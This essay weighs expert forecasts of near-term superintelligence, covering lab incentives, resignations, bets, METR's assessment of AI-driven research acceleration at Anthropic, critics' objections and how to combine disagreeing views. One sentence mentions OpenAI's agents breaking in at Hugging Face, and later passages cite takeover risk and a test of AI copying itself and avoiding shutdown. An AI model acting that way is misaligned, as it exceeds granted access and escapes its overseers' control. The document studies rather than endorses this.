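Suppose a reader thinks there is a 20 percent chance that superintelligence is near. If AI laboratory founders would believe it was near 90 percent of the time when that was true and 70 percent of the time when it was false, their sincere belief raises the chance only to about 24 percent. If someone whose opinions follow the evidence more closely would believe it 80 percent of the time when it was true and 20 percent of the time when it was false, that person's belief raises the chance from 20 to 50 percent.

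Inside knowledge ought to make a person more like the second case. An employee who has used an unreleased model for two months knows things about next year's products that outsiders can only guess. But this helps less with longer-range forecasts, because using that model doesn't tell the employee whether the three after it will be much better. 80,000 Hours expects progress to take longer than company leaders say, though perhaps by only a few years.

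The effects of knowledge and selection are also hard to separate. Samuel Marks, who works at Anthropic, wrote that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are", according to International Business Times. Senior staff may worry more because they know more, because the company's founders, who were worried themselves, promoted like-minded people, or because senior staff have spent longest among worried colleagues. Outside evaluators can check some of what insiders report, as METR did at Anthropic, if the company lets them publish their findings.

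### Interests on every side

Most groups in this debate have reasons to favor an early date and reasons to favor a late one, so anyone can easily find a reason why an opponent might skew a forecast.

| Speaker | Reasons to favor an early date | Reasons to favor a late date |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory leaders | Attract capital and ambitious staff | Avoid regulation and public fear |
| Founders with a rival method | Promise investors quick results from it | Persuade investors that the leading method will fail |
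| Officials opposed to regulation | Present AI as a race against China | Call safety rules premature |
| Safety organizations | Show donors that the work is urgent | Avoid the embarrassment of a missed date |
| Authors and commentators | Sell alarm | Sell reassurance or debunking |

The laboratories have the most money at stake. Anthropic plans to spend $900 billion on computing infrastructure by 2045, according to The Irish Times' *Anthropic shares jump 17% after record Wall Street listing* (2026). Investors will find that easier to accept if they expect AI to do much of the world's work soon. Anthropic's seven founders sold more than 23 million of their shares at $83 each, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026). That comes to about $1.9 billion, or between 1 and 2 percent of what they owned. The sale gave them a reason to want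 a high price that week, but it was too small to suggest that they have lost faith in the company.

The founders have promised to give 80 percent of their equity to charity, which should weaken their financial motive but doesn't remove it. Lake (2026), in *British-born Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark is a multi-billionaire*, estimates Jack Clark's wealth at $23.3 billion and points out that he can revoke his pledge. If he keeps the pledge, he will still have more than $4 billion. Even a founder who sincerely wants to give money away has a reason to want more of it to give.

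LeCun has the opposite interest, because his company, AMI Labs, is more attractive to investors if they think LLMs will stall. This could bias his claims about LLMs, but it is less likely to bias his forecast of when human-level AI will arrive, since a founder with a rival method has no obvious reason to say it is a long way off.

Politicians' statements may be the hardest to interpret. The National's *Anthropic commits 5% stake to 'public benefit fund' amid growing AI backlash* (2026) reported that President Trump had called anxieties about AI a "hoax" and opposed regulation, arguing that it would help China. He could say both things whether he had been briefed to expect superintelligence in 2028 or 2078. If anything, believing that superintelligence was close would make the race with China seem more urgent.

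Leaders also have to keep their employees happy. *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation* (Stan, 2026) reports that Brockman, OpenAI's president, told staff he had no plans to give a second $25 million to Leading the Future, a political fund that works against AI regulation. *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down* (Lovely, 2026) attributes the change of plan to pressure from inside the company. A chief executive whose researchers fear AI has a reason to sound worried in front of them, even if his investors would prefer him to sound excited.

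Safety organizations depend on donors who think the danger is real. Redwood Research, which helped investigate the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, relies on a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy). Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, writes that the next wave of such funding depends on AI companies going public. So groups that warn about these companies may also receive more money when the companies' shares rise. That gives them a reason to go easy on the companies, in addition to the reason their donors' beliefs give them to exaggerate the risk. Outsiders can't tell which reason is stronger.

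Writers have less money at stake but face a similar problem. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with Nate Soares, and Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor wrote *AI Snake Oil*. Any of the four would find it awkward to say publicly that the other side had been right.

### Doubt as a political tool, and warnings as marketing

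From the 1950s, tobacco companies fought regulation by promoting the idea that scientists had not settled whether smoking caused cancer. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who thinks advanced AI is very dangerous, warns in *AI Risk Skepticism* (2021) that AI companies could do the same. He borrows a distinction from Seth Baum, a catastrophic risk researcher who wrote about skepticism as a political tool in 2018. Intellectual skepticism aims to understand the subject better, while politicized skepticism has another aim, such as preventing regulation.

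In 2018 there were only hints of politicized skepticism about superintelligence. Nobody was running advertising campaigns, and most of the argument took place in journals. But academic researchers had a motive to play the idea down, because the field had suffered before from promising too much. Britain's Science Research Council, for example, slashed its funding for AI after a critical report in 1973. Company heads had a motive too. Mark Zuckerberg was then among the executives who dismissed worries about superintelligence, but by July 2025, when Meta was trying to build it, he wrote that it was in sight. His commercial interest had changed, but AI had also improved enormously, so we can't tell from this alone which one changed his mind.

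The tobacco comparison has two weaknesses. First, many of the people who know most about frontier AI build it for a living, whereas doctors with no stake in cigarettes could study lung cancer. Second, by late 2026 some of the loudest warnings about AI were coming from people with very valuable stock, although the comparison suggests that people with money in AI will deny the danger. Yampolskiy similarly argued that anyone whose stock options depend on unobstructed development will struggle to accept that AI is unsafe.

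Critics explain this by saying that the warnings are marketing, since a product that could threaten humanity sounds powerful enough to be worth buying. Companies could also express concern to look responsible and keep regulators away, much as oil companies advertise their wind farms. The Business Times' *The end might be nigh. Here, have some Anthropic shares* (2026) lists three possibilities: the insiders are exaggerating for funding or relevance, they are spectacularly wrong, or they are right. These can overlap, since a person can sincerely fear superintelligence, enjoy the attention and be wrong about the date by ten years.

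The marketing theory can account for a chief executive who says that AI is dangerous and his own company is the careful one. It is much less convincing for Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in September, ten weeks before the IPO, Hubinger publicly agreed with a colleague who had just quit in alarm. He put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10 percent, and said Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for making superintelligence safe. A company is unlikely to want its investors to read that, so his statement is good evidence that he believes it. It doesn't include a date for superintelligence, however.

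A rising Anthropic share price also doesn't show that investors have considered the warnings and rejected them. The Business Times points out that investors who buy the shares will profit if the fears are overblown, and if everyone dies, the loss of their money won't matter.

### Resignations and forfeited shares

An action can be more informative than a statement if an insincere person would have had too much to lose by taking it. The relevant loss is what the person expected to lose at the time, minus whatever they gained, including fame.

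By this standard Hinton's departure from Google in 2023 was not a very strong signal, because he was 75 and told the BBC that it was time to retire. But he no longer has an employer to protect, so readers can take his later statements closer to face value. They still can't treat his numbers as measurements, and he doesn't present them that way.

Daniel Kokotajlo risked much more. When he left OpenAI in 2024, he refused to sign an agreement not to criticize the company, although he expected to lose shares that made up most of his family's wealth. After a public outcry, OpenAI said it wouldn't take back former employees' vested shares. He couldn't have known that when he refused, so his refusal is still strong evidence that he cared about being free to speak. But he has changed his forecast several times since then, so the refusal can't be evidence that all of those dates are right.

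Jacob Coxon's case is more complicated. He worked on training models at OpenAI and then Anthropic for about three years, and announced his resignation on 8 September 2026. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company*, reported that he left Anthropic after four months, two months before any of his shares would have vested. He gave up a stake in a company that was about to go public, but he also gained a large audience. His resignation post had more than 115 million views by the next day.

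He also still owned shares in OpenAI. At Stanford in November, the political scientist Rob Reich asked whether this hurt his credibility, and Coxon called the shares "blood money" but admitted that he liked money, according to NDTV's *I Like Money, Bro*. He said he would donate them if he thought it would change anything. A few days later, after people mocked him online, he committed the full value of the shares to AI safety organizations, The Standard's *'Insane' to see AI in hands of private giants* (2026) reported.

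Neither decision about the OpenAI shares is strong evidence of what he believed. Someone could easily keep his money and enjoy it whether or not he thought the world might end by 2030. He made the later promise under public pressure, so embarrassment may explain it just as well as conviction. Giving up the Anthropic shares is better evidence, since he did it before the public was paying attention.

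Coxon was well placed to make his best-known claim. He wrote that AI's builders sincerely think it may wipe out humanity before the decade is over. This is a claim about his colleagues' beliefs, and he had heard them talk in private at two companies. Hubinger largely confirmed it. Coxon's warning to AFP that highly dangerous systems could exist by the end of 2027 depends instead on how well AI can automate research, and giving up shares doesn't make anyone better at predicting that. He also made two admissions that are easier to believe because they weaken his story. He told Axios that he hadn't seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of its rivals, and he told the Stanford audience that he wasn't sure he had been right to leave.

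One resignation from a large company is also less surprising than it looks. If one employee in a thousand would quit in public alarm regardless of the evidence, a company of 5,300 would have about five such resignations. Newspapers cover the person who leaves, not the hundreds who saw the same models and stayed. The decision to stay is hard to interpret too, since some will be unworried, some will be waiting for their shares to vest, and others will think they can do more good inside.

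### Wagers

A bet forces people to attach a number to what they believe. Someone who risks $300 to win $100 on an event expects to profit only if they think it has more than a 75 percent chance, because the break-even probability is the amount risked divided by the whole pot:

break-even probability = 300 / (300 + 100) = 0.75

Someone who bets that superintelligence will cause human extinction can't collect after being proved right. Yudkowsky and the economist Bryan Caplan got around this in 2017. Caplan paid Yudkowsky $100 immediately, and Yudkowsky agreed to pay back $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI hadn't wiped out humanity by the start of 2030. Doubling the money over thirteen years amounts to a loan at about 5.5 percent a year above inflation. Someone happy to borrow at that rate could take the bet without believing in extinction at all, so accepting it doesn't show that Yudkowsky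 put the chance of extinction above 50 percent. We know from Yudkowsky's other writing that he is sincere, so the bet adds little.

The bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage on ten listed tasks avoids this difficulty, since both men should be around to settle it after the end of 2027. Both probably care more about their reputations than the money, so they have a strong reason to bet only on what they believe. Until the deadline, though, the bet shows only that two well-informed people sincerely disagree.

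## How to find the point on which the experts disagree

The bet between Marcus and Brundage shows that they disagree, but not which claim they disagree about. A reader can find that claim by writing out the argument for a near date as a chain of claims and looking for the first one that only one of the two experts would accept. That claim is usually their crux, meaning that settling it would change one side's mind.

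Most arguments for superintelligence within a few years have four links:

1. Speed-up: AI already makes AI research noticeably faster.
2. Compounding: faster research produces better AI, which speeds up research again, until AI can replace human AI researchers.
3. Breadth: AI that can do this soon exceeds the best experts in every other field.
4. Impact: the world then changes fast.

Each link needs a deadline, since many skeptics would accept all four for some distant year. Suppose a proponent sets the deadline at the end of 2030. He gives the speed-up a 95 percent chance, compounding an 80 percent chance if the speed-up is real, and breadth an 80 percent chance if AI has replaced human researchers. Multiplying these puts the chance of superintelligence by this route at about 61 percent. A skeptic whose estimates are 90, 50 and 20 percent gets 9 percent.

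If the skeptic adopted the proponent's figure for the speed-up, her total would rise only to 9.5 percent. His figure for compounding would raise her total to 14 percent, and his figure for breadth would raise it to 36 percent, so the two should spend their time arguing about breadth.

The calculation leaves out impact because a superintelligence could exist in a data center before it had changed much in the outside world. The calculation also covers only one route to superintelligence. LeCun expects progress to come from a different kind of AI, which people might invent without much help from today's models.

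### The speed-up: what METR found at Anthropic

Most of the new evidence in November 2026 was about the speed-up. METR examined Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reported that four METR researchers did the work. They saw test scores for unreleased models, data on training methods and computing power, headcounts and internal surveys, and interviewed about 15 key staff. Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes METR's description of this access, which adds that Anthropic withheld a few things it considered too sensitive.

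In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November 2026, METR judged that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but said it would not be surprised if the true figure was closer to 1.3 or 3 times. Anthropic's index of test scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Both estimates apply to well-specified tasks, the kind a computer can grade. Chan and Huamani noted in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR's staff didn't entirely agree among themselves.

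METR was confident that faster growth in the computing power used to train models had not caused the change. It guessed that Anthropic's use of AI accounted for about 80 percent of the acceleration by October, though it thought other causes had probably played a large role in late 2025. Staff described AI mainly as an assistant. In *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, Rodriguez quotes one who had seen people find promising directions because they could "spam 10 ideas at Claude and just see what sticks."

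Outsiders can't check most of this. METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence that METR found most informative, including the analysis of what might slow progress down. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said in a statement, reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. METR acknowledged that the public has to rely on its judgment more than is ideal. Even METR's researchers were unsure how to fit the redacted evidence together.

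In August, Anthropic had publicly claimed less acceleration than outsiders later reported. This counts against the suspicion that the company, two weeks before its IPO, was glad to have them say that its research was accelerating rapidly. Its safety policy sets a threshold at two years of progress in one, and its August risk report put the speed-up at "less than a factor of 2". According to Rodriguez, METR calculated 1.97 from Anthropic's private figures. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reported that METR told readers the public version "overall understates" the acceleration. In a companion review of the risk report (2026), METR also found it plausible that the models Anthropic had in mid-July had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

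Anthropic then changed its position. In its IPO filing of 2 November, it warned that it might be near the threshold, and in the version of 10 November it treated the threshold as reached, according to Playtech's *Anthropic a declanșat alarma privind inteligența artificială capabilă să se îmbunătățească singură*, which relays a Gizmodo report. Crossing the threshold means the company has to consider expensive new security measures, so a wish to impress investors doesn't explain the whole sequence well.

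The philosopher Toby Ord made the best-known objection to the estimate. Anthropic's Mythos model came from a much larger training run than earlier models, and larger runs tend to bring a one-off jump in ability. Allowing for that jump, Ord thinks the test scores show that progress sped up by a factor of only about 1.4. Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research replied that the test scores weren't METR's main reason for its conclusion, just the part that Anthropic had not redacted. He may be right, but readers have to take his answer to a specific objection on trust.

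Progress on tests can also speed up for reasons unrelated to AI doing research. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found in April that three of four measures of AI ability showed strong evidence of acceleration, and traced it to reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering. Reasoning models can't easily explain METR's result, because they first appeared in late 2024, inside the earlier period that METR used for comparison. A better alternative explanation is that Anthropic was catching up. METR accepts that the company's progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make an ordinary pace look fast afterward.

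### Compounding: from a faster pace to a date in 2027

Lifland and colleagues used METR's numbers to estimate that AI had raised the pace to 1.7 times the historical pace. If the 80 percent applies on a multiplicative scale, the calculation is 2 to the power 0.8, or about 1.74. The same calculation gives 1.2 for the bottom of METR's range and 2.4 for the top, so the starting point of Lifland and colleagues' forecast is quite uncertain.

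Even a speed-up of 1.7 surprised them. Less than three months earlier, Kokotajlo's version of their model, the most aggressive one, had given less than a 4 percent chance of a speed-up that large by November 2026. That speed-up put the real world about five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. They then used several methods to estimate when a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) would arrive.

| Method | Arrival of SAR |
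|---|---|
| Extend AI's recent progress in "research taste", its judgment about which research to do | July or September 2027 |
| Extend staff reports of how much AI speeds up their work | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in speed-up for each point of a general capability index | July or December 2027 |
| Run their full model, keeping only simulations with a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 |

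Lifland and colleagues did not give any single row most of the weight. They concluded that SAR would likely arrive in 2027 and that Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) had a 35 to 65 percent chance of arriving before 2028. Both forecasts assume no substantial deliberate slowdown. The agreement between rows is weaker evidence than it looks, because most of them start from figures that METR or Anthropic supplied, and all of them assume that recent trends continue. Lifland and colleagues also warned that self-reports may be too bullish and that they might have made modeling errors because they published quickly.

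One measured speed-up doesn't by itself show that progress will compound. Suppose Anthropic now makes in 12 months the progress that used to take two years. If each further two years' worth took half as long as the last, ten years' worth would take about 23 months in total. If each took 90 percent as long, it would take about 49 months, and if the pace stayed doubled, it would take 60. Which of these happens depends on whether AI's help grows faster than the difficulty of finding new ideas.

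METR looked for obstacles and saw no sign that a lack of new algorithms, computing power or data would seriously limit progress in the next 12 months. But its view of the obstacles changed several times during the investigation, so it wasn't confident in this conclusion.

People who already accepted the rest of the chain changed their forecasts a lot. Ryan Greenblatt, also of Redwood Research, had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year. He said he had been seriously wrong and that the findings made superintelligence within one to two years seem much more likely to him. Shlegeris put the chance that AI companies build superintelligence within the next year at about one in three.

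Christiano's three-year warning is harder to place on the chain because he gives a single judgment about the final outcome, so a critic can't tell which link he is least sure of. He must give compounding and breadth a serious chance, since AI that could do only AI research would struggle to take over the world. Mother Jones quoted another remark in which he gave a "reasonable chance" that, within six months, a disaster kills very large numbers of people or someone overthrows the government. The magazine called that timing an outlier even among people who fear AI takeover.

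### Tadepalli's objections

When the economist Karthik Tadepalli first checked METR's result against public data, he largely confirmed it. Rodriguez cites that finding, but Tadepalli changed his mind on 22 November and explained why in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (2026).

He first questions what caused the speed-up. METR ruled out training compute as the cause, but not experimental compute, the computing power used to try out ideas before a full training run. In Greenblatt's model, doubling experimental compute relative to its usual trend would make progress 1.24 times as fast with no extra help from AI. Tadepalli thinks Anthropic almost certainly increased experimental compute, because a company has good reason to give its researchers more of it when they become more productive.

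This is a good point, but it explains only part of the speedup. If the pace doubled and extra computing power accounts for a factor of 1.24, a factor of about 1.6 is left to explain. And if Anthropic bought the extra computing power because AI had made its researchers more productive, some of the 1.24 is also due to AI.

He next challenges the claim that AI makes each researcher many times faster. In informal Slack polls, Anthropic staff used emoji reactions to report how much the latest model sped up their work. In October the figure reached 12 times. Staff using Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier had reported about half that, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR treated these polls as very weak evidence, but Tadepalli and Cotra had both used them to show that AI's help could explain the whole acceleration. In Greenblatt's model,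 researchers who work seven times faster raise the overall pace only about 1.6 times, because they still have to wait for experiments.

Tadepalli now thinks that seven is absurdly high. If it were right, Anthropic should prefer losing 98 percent of its researchers to losing its best AI models, and he doubts that its staff would agree. OpenAI asked its own researchers a similar question and estimated that the median researcher would give up 30 percent of the team's computing power, or 40 percent of its people, to keep the best current AI instead of going back to GPT-5.2. Tadepalli calculates that this implies the AI makes researchers only about 1.3 times faster and raises the overall pace to 1.10 to 1.12 times the old one.

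That comparison probably understates AI's help. The OpenAI answers measure how much newer models add to GPT-5.2, which was already a useful assistant, rather than how much AI adds to a researcher working alone. Tadepalli allows that the true figure is higher, but not by much.

Other attempts to measure the effect on individuals fall in between. In a May survey, METR (2026) found that people reported a median threefold gain in speed from AI but only a 1.4- to 2-fold gain in the value of their work, which suggests that asking about speed produces inflated answers. METR (2026) had also criticized an earlier Anthropic staff survey that month for its small sample and how it framed its questions. Thomas Kwa (2026) of METR used the amount of code merged instead of self-reports. Anthropic staff were merging eight times as much code a day as in 2021–2024, and on standard economic assumptions he concluded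 that coding agents had more than doubled each researcher's productivity. This assumes that the new code is as good as the old, and some of his colleagues disagree with him.

Multiplying Tadepalli's figures for experimental compute (1.24) and AI's help (1.12) gives a rough combined pace of about 1.4, which matches the pace Ord found in the test scores and falls within METR's range. So the experts disagree about the size and cause of the speed-up, but none of them claims that AI gives no help. Still, a pace of 1.4 with little of it due to AI is much weaker evidence for compounding than a pace of 2 that is mostly due to AI.

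He also points to Google DeepMind, which many people had dismissed. If better internal models let a company pull away from its rivals, DeepMind should have fallen further behind, but its new Gemini models caught up on public tests. Tadepalli concedes that DeepMind may still trail on unreleased models. The comeback is evidence against one company locking in a lead, but the whole industry could still be accelerating.

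His most important objection is that Lifland and colleagues' model treats the step from SAR to TED-AI as one more milestone in AI research, so evidence of faster research automatically moves its forecast for TED-AI earlier. Many people who expect later dates reject this assumption because they think AI will need data from other fields, which takes time to collect however good the AI researchers are. METR studied only AI research at one AI company, so its findings should not change their minds. Tadepalli finds the obstacle plausible but says he hasn't thought about it enough to take a firm position.

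Rodriguez reports METR's partial reply that test scores can also understate progress. AI's mathematics scores have not begun to rise much faster, yet AI has begun to make progress on problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades. But mathematicians can check a proof line by line, which makes their subject unusually suitable for training AI. Progress in mathematics is therefore weak evidence of progress in fields where experts take years to find out whether a decision was right, or never do.

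### What AI does in real research

Naam disputes how far compounding has got. Forecasters often rely on METR's time horizon. Benjamin Todd of 80,000 Hours used an index of AI ability to estimate that the most powerful current models could complete tasks of 30 to 40 hours.

In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, Naam compares such estimates with what OpenAI and Google have published about their own staff's use of AI. At an 80 percent success rate, AI could do real tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. He had already raised the OpenAI figure to allow for unclear instructions and faulty tools. Estimates based on the index at the same success rate were 33 times too high for OpenAI and 41 times too high for Google, and the original *AI 2027* scenario was more than 100 times too high.

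Part of the gap was expected. METR measures its tasks by how long they take a skilled programmer who is new to the project, and someone who knows the project may be up to ten times faster. Naam credits METR and the AI Futures Project for pointing this out, but the gap is larger than a factor of ten.

The gap matters less if the length of real tasks AI can do is growing as quickly as the length of test tasks. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, so AI would close the gap in 20 months if the length doubled every four months. Naam replies that the length of real tasks is growing more slowly. OpenAI's figure grew much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts implied, and if that continues, the forecast dates in 2027 are badly wrong. Four months is a short period for judging a trend, but this is the best public series available.

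His data are also compatible with METR's finding. A researcher can get a lot of help from an assistant that does 16-minute jobs reliably, especially if she runs fifty at once and throws away the failures. So short tasks don't disprove the speed-up, but they do make it harder to believe that AI is about to replace the researcher, as SAR requires. Naam also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who found that higher spending and other inputs appear to explain much of Anthropic's faster pace, but left open how much was due to AI.

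Dan Williams, who calls for responsible skepticism, accepts every link in a weaker or slower form. A skeptic like this has no single crux, because small doubts at each link can together add decades to his timeline. He could be wrong about any one of them without having to change his overall view much.

### Kokotajlo and Erdil

Kokotajlo and Erdil had argued over compounding and breadth well before METR's investigation. In November 2023 they and Cotra held a written discussion titled "AI Timelines" on LessWrong, a forum popular with AI safety researchers. Each gave a median date for AI able to do 99 percent of the jobs people can do entirely remotely. Kokotajlo's was 4 years away (about 2027), Cotra's 13 years (about 2036) and Erdil's 40 years (about 2063).

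Much of their disagreement was about transfer, meaning whether AI that does well on tasks like those in its training can handle very different ones. Erdil expected transfer to be hard, and expected more obstacles to appear as researchers removed the known ones. Kokotajlo expected AI to automate AI research first and then use the extra research to get past the remaining obstacles, and Cotra's view was between the two.

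In April 2025 Kokotajlo appeared on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast with Scott Alexander to present *AI 2027*. Two weeks later Erdil appeared on it with Tamay Besiroglu, a co-founder of Mechanize. Erdil and Besiroglu argued that AI research depends on experiments as well as on clever researchers, so millions of AI researchers sharing the same chips would soon run short of computing power for their experiments. They compared talk of an "intelligence explosion" to calling the Industrial Revolution a horsepower explosion. Horsepower rose enormously, but so did much else that the revolution needed.

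*AI 2027* already partly answers this. In the scenario, a company runs 300,000 copies of an AI researcher, each thinking about 50 times as fast as a person, which is equivalent to 15 million researchers. But algorithms improve only about 50 times faster than before, because there isn't enough computing power for all their experiments. So both men accept that computing power limits progress. They disagree about whether a fiftyfold speed-up is possible despite that limit, and nobody has observed a speed-up close to that size.

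By then, Erdil had moved his date for AI that can do any remote job to about 2045, roughly 18 years earlier than his 2023 answer, although the definitions differ slightly. He and Besiroglu expect explosive economic growth once AI can do most work, which is closer to Kokotajlo's view than to that of most economists.

### Where each person leaves the chain

A dash means that the person's argument here doesn't turn on that link.

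| Person | Speed-up | Compounding | Breadth | Impact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues | Yes, about 1.7 times from AI | SAR likely in 2027 | 35–65% before 2028 | Fast |
| Christiano | Yes | Serious chance within three years | Serious chance within three years | Fast, with a high risk of takeover |
| Tadepalli | Smaller, with less of it from AI | Evidence overstated | Unproved | – |
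| Naam | Impressive, but on short tasks | Much slower than forecast | – | – |
| Erdil (2025) | – | Limited by experiments | Likely to take decades | Very fast once AI can do most work |
| Narayanan and Kapoor | – | Doubtful | Doubtful | Slow, because organizations adapt slowly |
| Williams | Yes | Slower | Patchier and weaker | Slower |

This explains why the same METR report shifted some people's forecasts by years and others' hardly at all. Greenblatt and Lifland already accepted most of the later steps in the argument, so a surprising estimate of the speed-up directly changed their dates. Someone with Erdil's view could accept METR's estimate and still doubt that the faster pace will last or extend to other fields.

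### Two attempts to find the crux together

The Forecasting Research Institute tried to do this systematically in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024). It brought together 22 people who disagreed about whether AI will cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The concerned group, all specialists, put the chance at 20 percent, and the skeptical group, mainly superforecasters, put it at 0.12 percent. The participants looked for questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds the most.

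Neither group moved much toward the other. One of the best questions they found was whether METR or a similar organization would conclude before 2030 that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The institute calculated that learning the answer would, on average, close only about 5 percent of the gap between the groups, or 1 percentage point out of 20.

This partly follows from how probabilities work. Suppose someone puts the risk at 20 percent and thinks there is a 25 percent chance of a worrying test result. If that result would raise her estimate to 32 percent, its absence must lower it to 16 percent, because the average of the two, weighted by their probabilities, must equal her current estimate (0.25 × 32 + 0.75 × 16 = 20). So nobody can expect, given their current beliefs, that the evidence will bring them around to the other side. A question narrows the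 gap between the two sides only if they expect different answers or would react differently to the same answer.

The study was more about risk than dates. Both groups put the chance that AI would surpass people in nearly all economically important fields by 2100 at close to 90 percent, so they agreed that it would probably happen. When the institute asked about a wider set of severe harms over the next thousand years, the groups' estimates moved closer together, to 30 percent for the skeptics and 40 percent for the concerned group, which suggests that part of their dispute is about speed.

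In November 2025, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Thomas Larsen of *AI 2027* joined Narayanan and Kapoor to write *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, which lists what they agreed on without giving probabilities. All five expected AI to saturate most existing tests soon, but they thought that it might still fail at mundane tasks and that "strong AGI" might not arrive this decade. They agreed that until strong AGI arrived, AI would be a normal technology, at least as important as the internet. They also agreed that strong AGI would not be a normal technology if companies developed and deployed it in the near future.

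That last agreement narrows the dispute considerably. Narayanan and Kapoor are best known for doubting AI's impact because the world adopts technology slowly. But here they accept that a sufficiently capable system would be an exception, at least once companies have deployed it. Much of their remaining disagreement with Kokotajlo must then be about compounding and breadth, and the new measurements are starting to provide evidence on both.

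The institute's study found that each side would change its views very little. The joint essay didn't measure changes of view, but it is more useful for finding where the experts disagree. It helped that its authors had already published detailed arguments, so they could work from positions everyone knew.

### What would favor each side by the end of 2027

The forecasts for 2027 make it possible to say now which observations would count for whom.

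| Link | Would favor the proponents | Would favor the skeptics |
|---|---|---|
| Speed-up | Outside evaluators find a doubled pace, mostly due to AI, at a second company | Evaluators find little at other companies, or Anthropic's pace falls back |
| Compounding | Anthropic's pace doubles again without a matching rise in computing power | The pace levels off, or each gain takes far more computing power |
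| Breadth | AI that improves at research also matches top specialists on long, hard-to-grade work in law or biology | AI does most AI research, but specialists elsewhere still have to correct its routine work |
| Impact | Whole companies reorganize around AI within months of a new model | Very capable models are on sale, but output and employment hardly change |

OpenAI's data on real tasks could provide the clearest test. From 16 minutes in October 2026, its 80 percent task length would reach about three hours by December 2027 if it doubled every four months, or about 36 minutes if it doubled once a year. A result near three hours would mean that Naam had trusted a short trend too quickly. A result near 36 minutes would be strong evidence against any forecast that still put SAR within months. For the comparison to work, OpenAI would have to keep publishing the figure and calculating it in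 the same way.

Another useful test is to repeat OpenAI's question about what researchers would give up to keep their AI, but with having no AI at all as the alternative, and to ask it at Anthropic too. SAR would mean that a company would rather give up all its human researchers than its AI. If the median answer at the end of 2027 is still 40 percent of the team, SAR has not arrived, regardless of test scores.

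Observations of impact will be less informative by then. A superintelligence that appeared in November 2027 would have had only a month to affect the economic statistics, so a lack of unusual changes in them wouldn't rule it out. Strong economic effects wouldn't settle much either, because ordinary AI can also produce them.

A deliberate slowdown would make the outcome harder to interpret. If laboratories pause training for six months or turn most of their computing power over to customers, and SAR doesn't arrive in 2027, Lifland and colleagues can fairly say that their condition wasn't met. They should say beforehand how long a pause, or how large a cut in research computing, would count. Skeptics should also decide in advance whether they would accept a company's announcement of an automated researcher that still needs people to choose its projects.

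## How to combine conflicting forecasts

The observations that could settle much of this dispute won't be available before the end of 2027. Someone who has to plan a budget or vote on a law before then may want to combine the experts' conflicting forecasts into one number, or at least a range. Philosophers have long argued about how far people should move toward the views of those who disagree with them, and statisticians have tested several ways of merging forecasts.

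### What disagreement should do to an opinion

In *Reflection and Disagreement*, Adam Elga (2006) imagines two friends who watch the same horse race and are each confident that a different horse won. Before the race, each thought the other equally good at judging races. On Elga's "equal weight view", each should now think the other is just as likely to be right. If one friend could reasonably be 70 percent confident in her own verdict whenever they disagreed, then after many races she would be almost certain that she was the better judge without having checked a single result, which is absurd.

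On this view, my confidence that I am right should match how confident I would have been, before thinking the question through, that I would be right in a disagreement of this kind. This doesn't require people to average their probabilities. For example, if I know that my friend can't think straight in hot weather, and the day was hot, I can favor my own answer.

This seems to force everyone to give up their opinions on every controversial subject. Elga replies that in messy disputes people seldom regard their opponents as equally likely to be right. His example is Ann and Beth, who disagree about abortion but also about souls, rights and the treatment of dying infants. Ann thinks Beth is wrong about most of these related questions, so she doesn't expect Beth to be right about abortion. Kokotajlo and Erdil are probably in a similar position, since they disagree about many related questions.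 Neither has to change his forecast much just because the other disagrees. An outsider with no opinion on those questions doesn't have this reason to favor one side, and should give the two men about equal weight unless there is some other reason to trust one more.

Thomas Kelly (2011), in *Peer Disagreement and Higher Order Evidence*, objects that the equal weight view ignores the evidence itself. Suppose the evidence supports a probability of 20 percent. One person gives 20 percent, and another misreads the evidence and gives 80. If they split the difference, both end up at 50 percent, whatever the evidence supports. On Kelly's "total evidence view", people should consider both the evidence and the fact that others read it differently. Even a mathematician with a correct proof should become less sure of it if one colleague after another examines and rejects it.

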